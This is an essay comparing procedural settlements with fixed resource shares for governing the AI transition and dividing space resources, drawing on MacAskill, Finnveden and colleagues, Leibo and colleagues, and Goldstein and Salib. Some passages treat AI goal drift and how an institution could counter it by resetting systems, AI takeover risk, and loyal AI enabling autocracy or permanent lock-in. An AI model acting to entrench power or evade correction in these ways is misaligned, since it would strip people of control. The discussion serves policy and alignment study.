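# Committing to open procedures instead of fixed resource shares during the AI transition

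## Background: procedures, shares and commitments that could last

Political commitments, such as constitutions and treaties, are attempts to bind people who come later. Most have eventually decayed because invaders arrived, founders died, or successors repealed or reinterpreted them. Some philosophers and AI researchers expect these causes of decay to weaken during the AI transition, the period when AI comes to exceed human ability in most domains and power and resources may change hands quickly. If they are right, an agreement made in that period could last longer than any before it.

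Writers who accept this disagree about what people should agree to. Some would fix only the procedures that settle who has a say in later decisions, who may leave, and when the parties may reopen the terms. Others would divide resources into fixed shares early, while nobody knows who will end up powerful. Still others would make no binding commitments. Minority values, meaning moral views that few people with power hold, are the hard case for a purely procedural agreement. People who hold them may get a vote, the right to leave and a chance to renegotiate, and still end up with no resources for what they care about.

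### How AI could make an agreement last

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives the fullest argument that very long commitments are feasible. Lock-in means that a state of affairs, such as a rule, a value or a distribution of power, becomes very hard to reverse. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Its argument starts from AGI and has three steps.

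The first concerns memory. Writing preserves little of what the writer thought, so nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma that a new technology raises. An institution with AGI could store and consult whole minds, such as emulations of human brains or AI systems that had questioned the founders at length about edge cases. Digital storage also allows error correction. If an institution keeps several copies of a file and goes by the majority, the chance that random damage corrupts the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Keeping the copies on different continents protects the file from an earthquake or a fire.

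Someone must also act on the stored goals. Human officials always have other desires, but AI officials might not if their builders can align them, meaning give them the intended goals. Alignment was unsolved when Finnveden and colleagues wrote, but they argue that lock-in needs only an easy version of it. Human-level systems would be enough, their goals could match the founders' values approximately, and an institution that can ban rival AI could use systems that were slow or expensive. A system's goals may also drift as it keeps learning about the world. The institution could counter this by often resetting its systems to a well-tested state. For a hard case, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, brief each with the evidence in a different order, and compare their verdicts. At the extreme, it could forbid any inquiry that threatened to unsettle the goals, which would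 halt progress in philosophy.

The last step of the argument, defence, assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power. Such an institution could field more loyal AI systems than there are people or disloyal machines. It could watch for weapons of mass destruction, rival centres of power, and anyone trying to leave for unclaimed parts of space. On this account, few things could end its rule from outside, chiefly alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of usable resources.

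They regard the steps on memory and defence as solid but are less certain about the one on faithful execution, because they cannot rule out every source of drift. They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, which even a completely stagnant society could achieve. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they treat a probability of at least 20 percent as the safer claim. They focus on whether such an institution is feasible and only briefly discuss whether anyone would want to build one.

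Dominance is the assumption most open to doubt, but the argument may not need it. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, describes two countries that align all their military and police AI with a treaty. Each would have to verify the other's systems by inspecting their internals. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, but much depends on whether it works in practice. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds the possibility of neutral "treaty bots" that enforce a bargain between states. Parties could set up such a bargain to run indefinitely, even if both came to regret it.

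MacAskill is also more willing than Finnveden and colleagues to call lock-in likely. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for twenty more, then use those twenty to secure another forty. In this picture, lock-in can happen without anyone ever deciding to make the government permanent.

The same methods can preserve almost any goal. Finnveden and colleagues' examples include reverence for a particular religion and the rule that future decisions be democratic. They find it plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. That is close to the procedural proposal, but it raises a problem that preserving a fixed creed does not. They warn that the methods that stop drift also stop learning, so whoever guards an open procedure must be able to tell a change of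 mind from a corruption. One sign of corruption they suggest is that an earlier copy of a mind, given a faithful summary of what the later copy wants, feels sure that the later copy has broken a rule the earlier one never wanted broken. A devout European of 1700 would probably react that way to a fair summary of what many of their descendants believe, and people still disagree about whether the descendants drifted or learned.

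### Resources beyond Earth

Durable agreements matter more because so much is left to divide. In a companion essay, Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill points out that the sun gives off about a billion times the energy of the sunlight that reaches Earth. (Calculated from Earth's size and distance from the sun, the ratio is a little over two billion.) Humanity uses only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that does reach Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that capturing a thousandth of the sun's output, and turning a tenth of that into useful work, would raise human energy use more than a billionfold.

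A country or company that reached these resources first could turn a short technological lead into a lasting one. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia's expansion. Russia grew its territory fiftyfold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better weapons, and it remains powerful largely because of that land. In space, the leader could outgrow the rest of the world without conquering anyone or making any other country poorer.

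Farther out, MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion galaxies within reach, each with around 100 billion stars. The minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99 percent of the speed of light is less than the sun emits in a minute. If a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles it first may keep it indefinitely. That defensive advantage is the speculative part of the argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse know of no standard treatment of the question and concede that popular portrayals of interstellar war suggest the opposite. They rely on the great distances involved and on the idea that a defender could fill the approaches to the system with dust, which would destroy anything arriving at such speeds.

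If they are right, the method of first allocation matters enormously, and every method favours someone. MacAskill observes that "finders keepers" favours whoever is powerful when settlement begins, while an auction favours the rich. A formula based on a principle could also go wrong if the principle is mistaken. Existing law does not settle the matter, since it is unclear which private uses of space resources the Outer Space Treaty forbids. Without an agreement, the stars would therefore most likely go to whoever arrives first.

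### Two kinds of settlement

A *procedural settlement* is an agreement that fixes how later decisions are made and leaves open who gets what. A *share settlement* assigns each party or value system a set portion of resources. A procedural settlement can include up to three guarantees. *Voice* guarantees a part in collective decisions, such as a vote, a seat or a veto. *Exit* guarantees the right to leave a community or arrangement and live under another. A *renegotiation right* guarantees the power to reopen the terms at set times or under set conditions. MacAskill's version of a renegotiation right is a clause under which a major new law lapses unless lawmakers renew it. The law could lapse after twenty years, for example, or after a certain amount of computation, because a great deal may happen in one calendar year in a society that runs on fast AI.

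Either kind of settlement can include a default and a floor. The *default* is what happens if the parties to a decision or renegotiation fail to agree. A *floor* is a minimum of resources or protection that no later decision may take away. A floor that consists of resources is a small share settlement, and so is a right to leave with a fixed portion of the common stock. Much of the argument over procedural settlements is about how many such portions they can contain and still count as procedural.

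MacAskill comes closest to the procedural position with two terms he coined, lock-out and viatopia. Lock-out means locking in a deliberately open-ended process or a ban on deciding something for now. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) describes viatopia as a state from which society can guide itself towards near-best outcomes, whatever those are.

### What makes a procedure fair

A person who loses under a procedure may ask why they should accept the result. Answers usually start from the distinction between three kinds of procedural justice that the political philosopher John Rawls drew in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999, revised edition; first published 1971).

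*Perfect* procedural justice requires an independent standard for the right result and a procedure that is sure to reach it. For example, several people want to divide a cake, and the fair division is an equal one. If the person who cuts the cake must take the last piece, they will cut it equally to get the largest piece possible.

*Imperfect* procedural justice still has an independent standard for the right result, but no workable procedure is sure to meet it. Rawls's example is a criminal trial. A court should convict the defendant if and only if the defendant committed the offence, but it can follow every rule carefully and still convict an innocent person.

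*Pure* procedural justice has no independent standard for a fair outcome. If people gamble voluntarily, nobody cheats, and nobody can expect to gain on average, then whatever distribution of cash results is fair, or at least not unfair. Rawls adds that the bets must actually have been made. Almost any distribution of money *could* have resulted from fair bets, so that possibility does not justify the existing one.

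Defenders of a procedural settlement can hardly have the perfect kind in mind. The cake-cutting procedure works because everyone wants the same thing and knows what an equal piece looks like, but the parties to a settlement of the far future would disagree about what the resources should be used for.

Pure procedural justice would let the parties stop arguing about outcomes, because any result of following the rules would be fair. But Rawls allows this only against a background of just institutions, which rivals making an agreement in the middle of a technological race may not have. If one party has most of the world's automated weapons when they negotiate, the conditions are not fair. A second obstacle is that Rawls applies the idea to people who produce goods together and acquire claims by doing so. He sets apart what he calls allocative justice, where a given stock of goods is divided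 among definite individuals with known desires, who did not produce the goods and have no prior claim to them. There he thinks it natural to share according to desires and needs, or else equally. Unclaimed galaxies look a lot like that stock. A defender of procedures can answer that most of the eventual recipients do not exist yet, so nobody knows their desires, and that a star is of little use until people cooperate to use it. This is a fair answer when the agreement is signed, but it weakens as the division approaches and the recipients become actual people whose desires can be known.

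That leaves the imperfect kind, where MacAskill's aim seems to belong. He speaks of near-best outcomes "whatever they may be", which implies that some outcomes are better than others by a standard nobody can yet state. (He allows that the standard might only be what people would prefer after ideal reflection.) The procedure is then a fallible way of finding something out, like a trial. Rawls puts all democratic politics in this category, and holds that citizens may be bound by a vote without having to think the result just. So people who hold a minority value can accept the procedure, lose, and consistently say that it reached the wrong result. Whether they could do anything about it would depend on what else the settlement guaranteed them.

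Rawls also describes an intermediate category, *quasi-pure* procedural justice. Principles of justice often rule out the extremes and leave a range of acceptable policies, and a policy within that range is just if a properly constituted legislature has enacted it. This may be the most defensible model for a procedural settlement, but someone has to set the range first, which means deciding something about outcomes.

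### Three groups and a hundred units

The difference between the two kinds of settlement is easier to see in an example where three groups must decide what to do with 100 units of unclaimed resources. Group A has 45 percent of the people, B has 40 percent and C has 15 percent. C cares about something that A and B ignore or oppose. Perhaps C wants large regions of space left as they are, while A and B want to build on everything.

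A share settlement in proportion to numbers gives C 15 units. If the 100 units were the output of the sun, C would receive, on MacAskill's figure, about 150 million times the energy of the sunlight that falls on Earth. Whether C should be content with this depends on how much it values additional resources and whether it cares what others do with theirs. If each further unit matters less than the one before, 15 units may give C nearly all it wants. If value rises in proportion to resources, C gets 15 percent of what it could have had. And if C cares how *everyone* behaves, for instance that nobody anywhere creates digital minds that suffer, it can keep its own 15 units free of such minds but has no say over the other 85.

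If the shares are replaced by a promise that the three groups will decide together, C cannot tell what that promise is worth until it knows the rules. In the table, A and B give C only what the rules force them to give, except where they need its support.

| Rule for dividing the 100 units | What C can expect |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing if A and B combine; possibly more than 15 if A or B needs C to outvote the other |
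| Unanimous consent, and nobody may use the resources until all agree | A strong bargaining position, at the risk of permanent deadlock |
| Unanimous consent, and the first to arrive keeps what it finds if talks fail | Little, unless C has good spacecraft |
| One person, drawn at random, decides everything | A 15 percent chance of all 100 units, otherwise nothing |
| Auction | Whatever C's wealth will buy, regardless of its numbers |

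The two unanimity rules give C the same veto and differ only in the default, but that difference makes C powerful under one rule and nearly helpless under the other. The random draw gives C 15 units on average, the same as the share settlement, but with an 85 percent risk of getting nothing. Under majority rule, no group can win alone and any two can win together, so C is formally as useful a partner as A. But A and B may find it much easier to work with each other, especially if they both oppose what C wants.

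The percentages may also change. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that if digital minds get the vote, a rule of one vote for each running copy would give most political power to whichever minds copied themselves fastest. C's part of the electorate could fall from 15 percent to 1 percent in a year, while a share fixed at the signing would still be 15 units.

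## The case for committing only to procedures

Group C could avoid most of these risks by taking its 15 units now, so anyone who asks it to accept an open procedure instead should give it a reason. The main reason offered is that nobody yet knows what the resources are best used for or who will exist to use them, and a mistaken division could be impossible to undo. William MacAskill has developed the fullest version of this argument. Parts of it are more than twenty years old, and its defenders disagree on the fairly basic question of whether people would ever come to agree if they had enough time.

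### Viatopia and lock-out

MacAskill thinks society should aim for what he calls viatopia, which he says means "by way of this place". In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he gives the example of people lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should be heading but know that higher ground would give them a better view. He thinks we can similarly work out what would put humanity in a good position without knowing where it should end up.

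He contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians decide on an ideal society and steer towards it. Protopians, a term adapted from the futurist Kevin Kelly, have no destination and solve the most urgent problems one at a time. Karl Popper recommended much the same approach decades earlier as "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill has some sympathy with protopians, but he expects the AI transition to bring many huge problems at once, and protopians have no way to rank them. For instance, they cannot say whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or to slow it down and invest in security and wisdom.

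MacAskill's sketch of a viatopia starts from Rawls's "primary goods", the things that rational people want whatever else they want. The equivalent for a whole society might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. MacAskill adds conditions that would help a society steer. A wide range of futures should stay possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, better arguments should tend to win, and the structure should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it. He calls the list provisional.

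Much of this is compatible with a share settlement, since groups that had already divided up the galaxies could still be rich, safe and reflective. The commitment to procedures comes from the idea of lock-out, which MacAskill explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, recorded in February 2026. His model is the United States Constitution, or at least an ideal version of it. In 1787 a few dozen delegates agreed on procedures that left later generations free to argue, experiment and amend. Giving absolute power to one family would also have locked something in, but it would have left far less for later people to decide.

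His example for the AI transition is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. Ships that leave later may never overtake those that left earlier, so the first departures could decide who owns most resources. He thinks this is reasonably likely, though not certain. He also thinks society is not yet capable of deciding how to govern or allocate space, or whether to allocate it at all. His earlier essay for Forethought describes milder versions. A treaty could make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or permit only missions that inspectors had verified as scientific. Restrictions on space resources could also start only once the space economy reached 1 percent of the size of Earth's. He says in the same essay that the world will probably not choose to delay.

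### The record of past utopias

MacAskill's simplest argument is historical. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have confidently described perfect societies that now look dystopian. Each generation made mistakes that its descendants found obvious. A utopia designed today would probably look just as bad to people who know better.

Later generations judged the old utopias by later standards, and would have disapproved whether morality had improved or merely changed. So the record shows that our descendants will probably dislike what we choose for them, but not that we would choose wrongly. That may be enough to make the case, though, because our descendants will have to live with the result, and anyone who values freedom has a reason to leave them room to choose. In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) defends a view of this kind, "long-term liberalism", which holds that freedom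 should be a central goal and that its distribution in the distant future often deserves particular concern.

A bigger gap is that the argument is against locking in a vision of the good society, which a share settlement need not do. If C takes its 15 units, it can change its mind about wilderness next century and use them differently. The best reply is that choosing the shareholders also requires moral judgments. Romans who had divided the world into permanent shares would presumably have left out their slaves. In his earlier Forethought essay, MacAskill asks whether future generations or digital people should get a share of space, and what to do about people who do not value distant star systems at all, and admits that he has no good answers. If a procedure can admit new parties later, people do not have to choose the right parties the first time.

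### Methods that correct themselves

A stronger argument is that procedures make mistakes easier to correct. MacAskill observes in the same essay that an agent with a somewhat wrong way of forming moral beliefs may correct it and arrive at the right view, whereas an agent with a somewhat wrong moral view will more likely try to preserve it. He was writing about what goals to give AI, but the point also applies to institutions. If an institution exists to maximise the number of devout believers, its officials have a strong reason to suppress evidence that devotion is a mistake, because that evidence threatens its purpose. If its purpose is instead to do whatever survives informed debate, they have a reason to consider the evidence, so its founders can get more things wrong and still do well in the end.

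People who treat one text as beyond question, or refuse to hear some witnesses, can defend that method as stubbornly as any creed. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says people may also have no interest in reflecting, or may reflect well but reach the wrong conclusion because they started from bad intuitions. Religious fundamentalists may decline to hear arguments that could make them lose their faith, and future technology could help them filter out such arguments. He thinks the most likely failure is that people accept the right conclusion and do nothing about it, as many do with the arguments for vegetarianism.

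This is partly why MacAskill wants power spread widely. He thinks any single ruler would probably hold the wrong moral view even after reflection, and that people reflect better when equals challenge them. On the path he finds most promising, groups that still disagree would trade. Someone who cares about Earth's biosphere could look after the nearby resources, while someone who wants as many happy lives as possible could take the distant stars. But he says such trades could fail, for instance if a majority outlawed what a minority values most.

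In writing about AI, the idea of specifying a method and leaving its result open goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. Yudkowsky later explained in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* that the AI would act only to the extent that most existing humans would want the same things under those conditions. For example, nearly all of them might object to an AI turning them into paperclips but still disagree about much else.

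This is a procedure only in a weak sense, because the deliberation is hypothetical and nobody votes, leaves or reopens the terms. Even if people would agree to something under ideal conditions, that does not mean they have agreed to it. C would also have no standing of its own. Its wish for untouched space would count only if most of extrapolated humanity came to share it.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2022) considers what the first group to build powerful AI should do. He expects that this group may have to use its AI to stop everyone else from destroying the world, but he agrees with critics that so few people should not then decide how the future goes. He thinks it would be a tragedy if any modern society locked in its morals, just as it would have been if the Romans had locked in theirs. In his view, the group should end the emergency and then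 leave decisions about the future to a process that allows for moral growth. If it did this properly, it would not matter which group it was.

Soares is fairly confident that the group would give up control, but his reasons are mostly about its members' character. He argues that people competent enough to align AI are likely to see the moral danger, and that the researchers he knows take egalitarian ideas for granted. C would want a stronger assurance before giving up a share.

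### Rules for people who never agree

The argument from self-correction assumes that good reflection leads to particular conclusions. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, a paper on AI alignment, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call this assumption doubtful and unnecessary. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They use "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would all arrive at one ethics. They compare it to Euclid's parallel postulate. Mathematicians who replaced that postulate got other geometries that were just as consistent, and Leibo and colleagues want to see what AI safety looks like without the axiom.

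Leibo and colleagues also offer evidence against the axiom. Some disagreements seem to persist even when people have more education, information and time to think. In one of their examples, people variously take fairness to mean equal portions, portions according to need, rewards according to effort, or respect for inherited rank, and each meaning leads to a different economy. Leibo and colleagues allow that better information could settle some disputes, but where value systems are incompatible, they think the task is to manage the conflict. Courts, legislatures, property rules and habits of compromise already do this for people who never change one another's minds. On this view, Yudkowsky is wrong to treat people's actual disagreements as noise to filter out, and they would instead ask "How can we live together?"

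This is a stronger argument for procedures than the hope of agreement, because the rules can work even if nobody ever learns what the best future is. But it weakens the case for waiting. If A, B and C will never agree, later talks will not produce a better verdict than talks held now, and they might as well divide the 100 units today. A defender of procedures can answer that circumstances change even when values do not, and that new parties will appear. Leibo and colleagues make continual adaptation one of their four design principles. That supports having standing rules for handling conflict, but a share settlement could include those too, so it is not a reason to leave the division itself undecided.

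Coexistence may also protect C less than it seems to. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes obey rules they dislike because they accept the process as legitimate, but at other times out of self-interest, habit or fear of the state. An arrangement can therefore be stable while its losers hate it. A and B have less reason to accommodate C if C can't disturb the peace. Local autonomy, another of the four principles, would let C live by its own rules on its own territory, but this would not give C what it wants, because C objects to what A and B build elsewhere.

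### Liberalism forever

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, favour open procedures but think that humanity already has good ones. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they argue that the best system for the far future is the familiar combination of markets and democratic government, adapted to new conditions. They separate the question of which outcomes are best, on which reasonable people disagree, from the question of which institutions will tend to find good ones. Their cautionary example is Marx, who identified real pressures in early industrial economies, such as falling wages and the accumulation of capital, and predicted that they would lead to a crisis. He did not foresee how liberal societies would respond, in particular that voters would build welfare states.

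Two of Goldstein and Salib's arguments for democracy bear directly on the case for procedures. The first is that democracy corrects errors, because voters can remove a government when they notice things going badly, without knowing the best policy in advance. They think this will matter more in the far future, when policy is more uncertain and a long-lived dictator could entrench a mistake for longer. The second is that democracy lets people with different values compromise, through voting, open deliberation and rights that protect minorities. This too may matter more if the population comes to include AI systems, copies of human minds and other beings with a wider range of goals than people have now.

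According to the error-correction argument, losers accept an election because they expect chances to win later. C does not meet this condition. A party with 40 percent support can reasonably expect such chances, but people who hold a value that almost nobody shares cannot, unless they expect to persuade the others.

Goldstein and Salib have some hope for persuasion. They argue that people who avoid unwelcome arguments put themselves at a disadvantage. A moral visionary who retreats to the desert, for example, may die there without followers. Those who stay and argue can win converts, though they also risk being convinced themselves. If open exchange favours truth over catchiness, moral views should improve. This argument assumes that isolation is a disadvantage. If star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect, a group could retreat to one and prosper there without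 correcting its moral errors.

Their case does not depend on moral progress, however. They think a society could lock in its values and still do very well, because markets satisfy preferences even when the participants are selfish. They concede that lock-in would be more worrying if welfare consists in objective goods, such as art or friendship, rather than in getting what one prefers. C's position is awkward on either view, because C cares about what happens to space itself, and a market will reflect that concern only as far as C can pay for it.

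Goldstein and Salib call viatopia "faint-heartedly" liberal, meaning that it sounds liberal in the abstract but could turn illiberal in practice. MacAskill formally defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Goldstein and Salib imagine a well-meaning group that could either seize power, with a 20 percent chance of reaching a society worth 50 percent of the maximum, or keep liberal institutions and be certain of 45 percent. The seizure is worth 10 percent in expectation, but it offers the only chance of a viatopia. This is a good reason not to treat the threshold as the goal. MacAskill could avoid this problem by comparing expected values directly, which would favour the liberal option by a wide margin.

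Goldstein and Salib's objection to the long reflection is harder to answer. Toby Ord and MacAskill had proposed a stable period, perhaps lasting centuries, in which humanity would work out what a good future is before doing anything irreversible. But an economy that grows by 3 percent a year becomes about 370 times larger in two centuries, and that much growth would change everything people were supposed to be reflecting on. To keep the world stable, someone would have to block even modest growth. And if the long reflection only means the debate that liberal societies already conduct, Goldstein and Salib do not see what the proposal adds.

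This charge applies less to the 2100 ban because the ban leaves the solar system open. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that a small fraction of the sun's output could raise energy use a billionfold. Energy use would take about 700 years to grow that much at 3 percent a year, but only 30 years if it doubled every year. The ban would therefore start to limit growth before 2100 only if growth were as explosive as MacAskill fears.

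### Who would write the rules

People still have to write an open procedure, and MacAskill (2026), in *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention*, suggests a way to bring them together. He uses "intelligence explosion" to mean a period in which AI speeds up technological progress about as dramatically as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did, but within months or years. He published the proposal as a rough note from research he did not plan to continue.

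The trigger would be a threshold that marks the start of the explosion. A panel of experts would decide when it had been reached, using technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators as guidelines. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested people like Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, perhaps with some sceptics. The threshold has to come late enough that politicians take the matter seriously and AI can help with the deliberation. It also has to come before AI poses a serious risk of takeover, and before any one country is so far ahead that other countries' threats no longer work.

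The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier AI development for one month once the panel had made its decision, and host the convention during the pause. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing AI models. MacAskill considers China and some European countries the important ones. He expects the United States would probably still be in charge, and compares the convention to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter the United States largely wrote.

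The delegates would draft treaties on matters that existing law barely covers, including limits on further AI development, who may have superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, and the ownership of newly valuable resources on Earth and in space. They would also have to decide what rights digital beings have and how to protect democracy once governments no longer need human soldiers or police. This is a lot to do in one month, but MacAskill answers that most of the drafting could happen beforehand, as it did with many national constitutions, and that the delegates could extend the pause or agree to put off particular decisions. One result he has in mind is a temporary restriction on claiming space resources.

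He acknowledges that the United States might soon be powerful enough to ignore whatever it had signed. He replies that it might comply anyway, since it would give up only a small part of an enormous gain in wealth, and that the treaties could include means of enforcement, such as moving further AI development into an international project. The first reply relies on trusting the strongest party. The second is better, but the strongest party would have to agree to enforcement during the convention, while it still needed something from the others. People like C might not even be represented at the convention, because delegates would represent countries and the holders of a minority value may not have one.

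### Can a process be easy to lock in and outcomes hard?

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill for 80,000 Hours, pointed out an apparent conflict in the procedural proposal. The easier lock-in is, the easier it is to lock in an open process, but the harder it is to avoid locked-in outcomes. MacAskill agreed that this is a tension, and offered lock-out and the example of the Constitution in reply. He had described a similar difficulty in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) as the "lock-in paradox", in which society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

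The two demands do not strictly contradict each other. If lock-in is hard in general, the open procedure will decay, but so will any tyranny, so the commitment was not needed much. The commitment matters if lock-in is easy, but then a majority could use the open process to close it and protect the result with the same tools that had protected the process. Defenders of procedures therefore have to explain why procedures would be easier to entrench than the outcomes they produce.

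MacAskill partly explains this when he discusses a coalition of democracies that builds superintelligence together. If five countries have to agree on their AI's instructions, they may disagree about what a good future is, but none of them wants the AI to help a president stage a coup in one of the others, so each has a reason to insist that it refuse. The resulting instructions would protect political competition without deciding who wins. Procedures can also last without AI. In his earlier essay for Forethought, MacAskill complains that researchers have known for decades of better voting methods than plurality rule, under which the candidate with the most votes wins, and that almost no major institution has adopted them. Changing a procedure shifts power, so those who hold power resist the change, which unfortunately entrenches bad procedures along with good ones.

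These arguments hold only if several parties can check one another. Wiblin remarked in the same conversation that if one party has a monopoly on power, an open process lasts only as long as that party allows it. Goldstein and Salib doubt that this is likely. They point out that no institution in history has had the uncontested dominance that Finnveden and colleagues assume, and that elections, divided government and individual rights exist largely to prevent it. They sounded less confident on Forethought's podcast in July 2026, where they discussed how AI could make autocracy more competitive. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and bureaucrats would no longer need the support of a human coalition.

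The 2100 ban raises the same difficulty more acutely. On MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, launching a probe at another galaxy takes little energy, so whoever enforces the ban has to catch every launch from anywhere in the solar system for more than seventy years. An authority that could do that could lock in much else too. Rival powers could share the job and watch each other, but then the ban would depend on unproven verification methods, and a single undetected launch might defeat it.

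### Whom a delay favours

The US Constitution barred Congress from prohibiting the importation of enslaved people before 1808, and another clause barred any amendment to that provision until the same year. The delegates could not agree on whether to ban the trade, so they postponed the decision. The postponement protected slave traders from a federal ban for twenty years, and the people they enslaved had no say in the agreement.

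A ban on leaving the solar system would also favour some parties while it lasted. C would get everything it wanted from interstellar space until 2100, with no guarantee of anything afterwards. People who want to fill the universe with happy lives would lose a little, because the expansion of the universe carries more of it out of reach every year, as Goldstein and Salib note. The expansion works over billions of years, so by a rough calculation they would lose well under a millionth of the galaxies now within reach by waiting until 2100. The ban would do much more harm to a group that wanted to leave in 2060 to escape persecution, or to a country that led in spacecraft in 2060 and had fallen behind by 2100.

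Relative power would change during the delay. With the solar system still open, whichever country captured most of the sun's energy could outgrow the others long before 2100, and would then dominate the talks about the stars. The delay is supposed to keep the decision open, but it could end up letting that country decide. To prevent this, the ban would need a companion rule for the solar system, and that rule would have to address who gets how much.

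Goldstein and Salib would rather create property rights early, in clear, medium-sized bundles, even if the first to arrive gets them. They argue that initial ownership need not last. Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates its market today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource, hoarding encourages others to invent substitutes, and governments can tax fortunes and break up monopolies. This is a strong argument about efficiency, but a weaker one about protecting minority values. Goldstein and Salib accept that if bargaining became nearly free, the main question left would be who starts with what, and C starts with no spacecraft and little to trade. A cheaper substitute for asteroid metal might spare some asteroids, but it cannot restore one that A has already mined.

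A defender of the ban can fairly reply that permission is not neutral either, because it allocates the stars to whoever launches first, even if nobody voted for that. A ban is also easier to reverse. Humanity can lift a mistaken ban after losing some decades, but it may be impossible to call the ships back if early settlement proves to be a mistake. That seems right, and it is the best argument for delay, but it works only if the authority that enforces the ban will actually lift it.

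It also leaves open what happens in 2100 if the parties have still not agreed. MacAskill generally prefers that major new laws lapse unless lawmakers renew them. If the ban lapsed this way, anyone could settle the stars, so the country with the best ships would have a strong reason to stall the talks. If the ban instead continued until everyone agreed to lift it, opponents of settlement would have a reason to stall. C would do badly if the ban lapsed and well if it continued.

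## The case for agreeing shares early

Waiting can also prevent some agreements, because they are possible only while the parties do not know who will come out ahead, just as a homeowner can buy fire insurance only before the house catches fire. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this to the AI transition. It accepts that people should usually put off decisions with lasting consequences, but argues that always delaying would prevent deals that everyone involved would have wanted. These deals depend on uncertainty about who will get the larger share, how much there will be to share, or which moral views will turn out to be right.

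### Insuring against defeat

Suppose two powers each have a 50 percent chance of taking all 100 units of a resource, and the loser gets nothing. Each values resources by their square root, so 100 units are worth 10 and the gamble is worth 5. A guaranteed 50 units are worth about 7.1, so both powers gain by agreeing now to split the resource equally. After one of them has won, it will refuse the same deal, because keeping all 100 units is worth 10 to it and keeping half is worth only 7.1.

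A power in this position would accept any guaranteed amount above 25 units, because the square root of 25 is 5. Economists call those 25 units the certainty equivalent of the gamble. Together, the two powers need 50 units to be no worse off than if they gambled, so they have another 50 to bargain over. If one side's chance of winning is *p*, it needs at least 100*p*² units and its rival needs 100(1 − *p*)², which leaves 200*p*(1 − *p*) to bargain over.

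| Stronger side's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker side would accept | Units to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 80% | 64 | 4 | 32 |
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| 99% | about 98 | 0.01 | about 2 |

Forethought gives a more dramatic example, involving the United States and China. One side gains a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take nearly everything, and ends up with 10,000 units while the other keeps 1. Both sides have logarithmic values, so going from 1 unit to 100 matters as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. At even odds, each would accept a guaranteed 100 units, and an equal split would give it 5,000. The stronger side would still accept an equal split if its chance of winning were as high as 92 percent. With square-root values, it would accept only if its chance were no higher than about 71 percent. The strength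 of the argument therefore depends on how quickly extra resources lose value to each side, which is hard to know for a government.

The surplus also tends to shrink with time. If both sides reason well from the same evidence, neither can expect the odds to move in a particular direction, but news will still move them. Suppose the odds are even today and will be 80–20 next year, in favour of one side or the other. In the square-root example, the surplus will then fall from 50 units to 32, whichever side is ahead. If the odds start at 80–20 and are equally likely to move to 90–10 or 70–30, the average surplus falls from 32 units to 30. Forethought proves the general result for the logarithmic case. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the side that is behind can offer it part of the surplus that delay would destroy in return for agreeing today.

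All this assumes that the rivals agree about the odds. If each believes it has an 80 percent chance of winning, each will demand 64 of the 100 units, which is impossible. With square-root values, no deal is possible if both sides put their own chances above 71 percent. Two governments that have each invested heavily in winning a race may well be that confident.

The insurance gain disappears if value is linear in resources, because a 50 percent chance of 100 units is then worth the same as a guaranteed 50. The parties might still agree on shares to avoid a war that would destroy some of the resources, but that would not be insurance. This is a serious limit, because many of the values that people want to protect in a settlement are roughly linear. For example, someone who wants as much untouched wilderness as possible would value each additional galaxy about as much as the last.

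If only one side has linear values, a deal is possible again and favors that side. The square-root side will accept anything above 25 units and the linear side anything above 50. If they divide the remaining 25 equally, the linear side gets 62.5.

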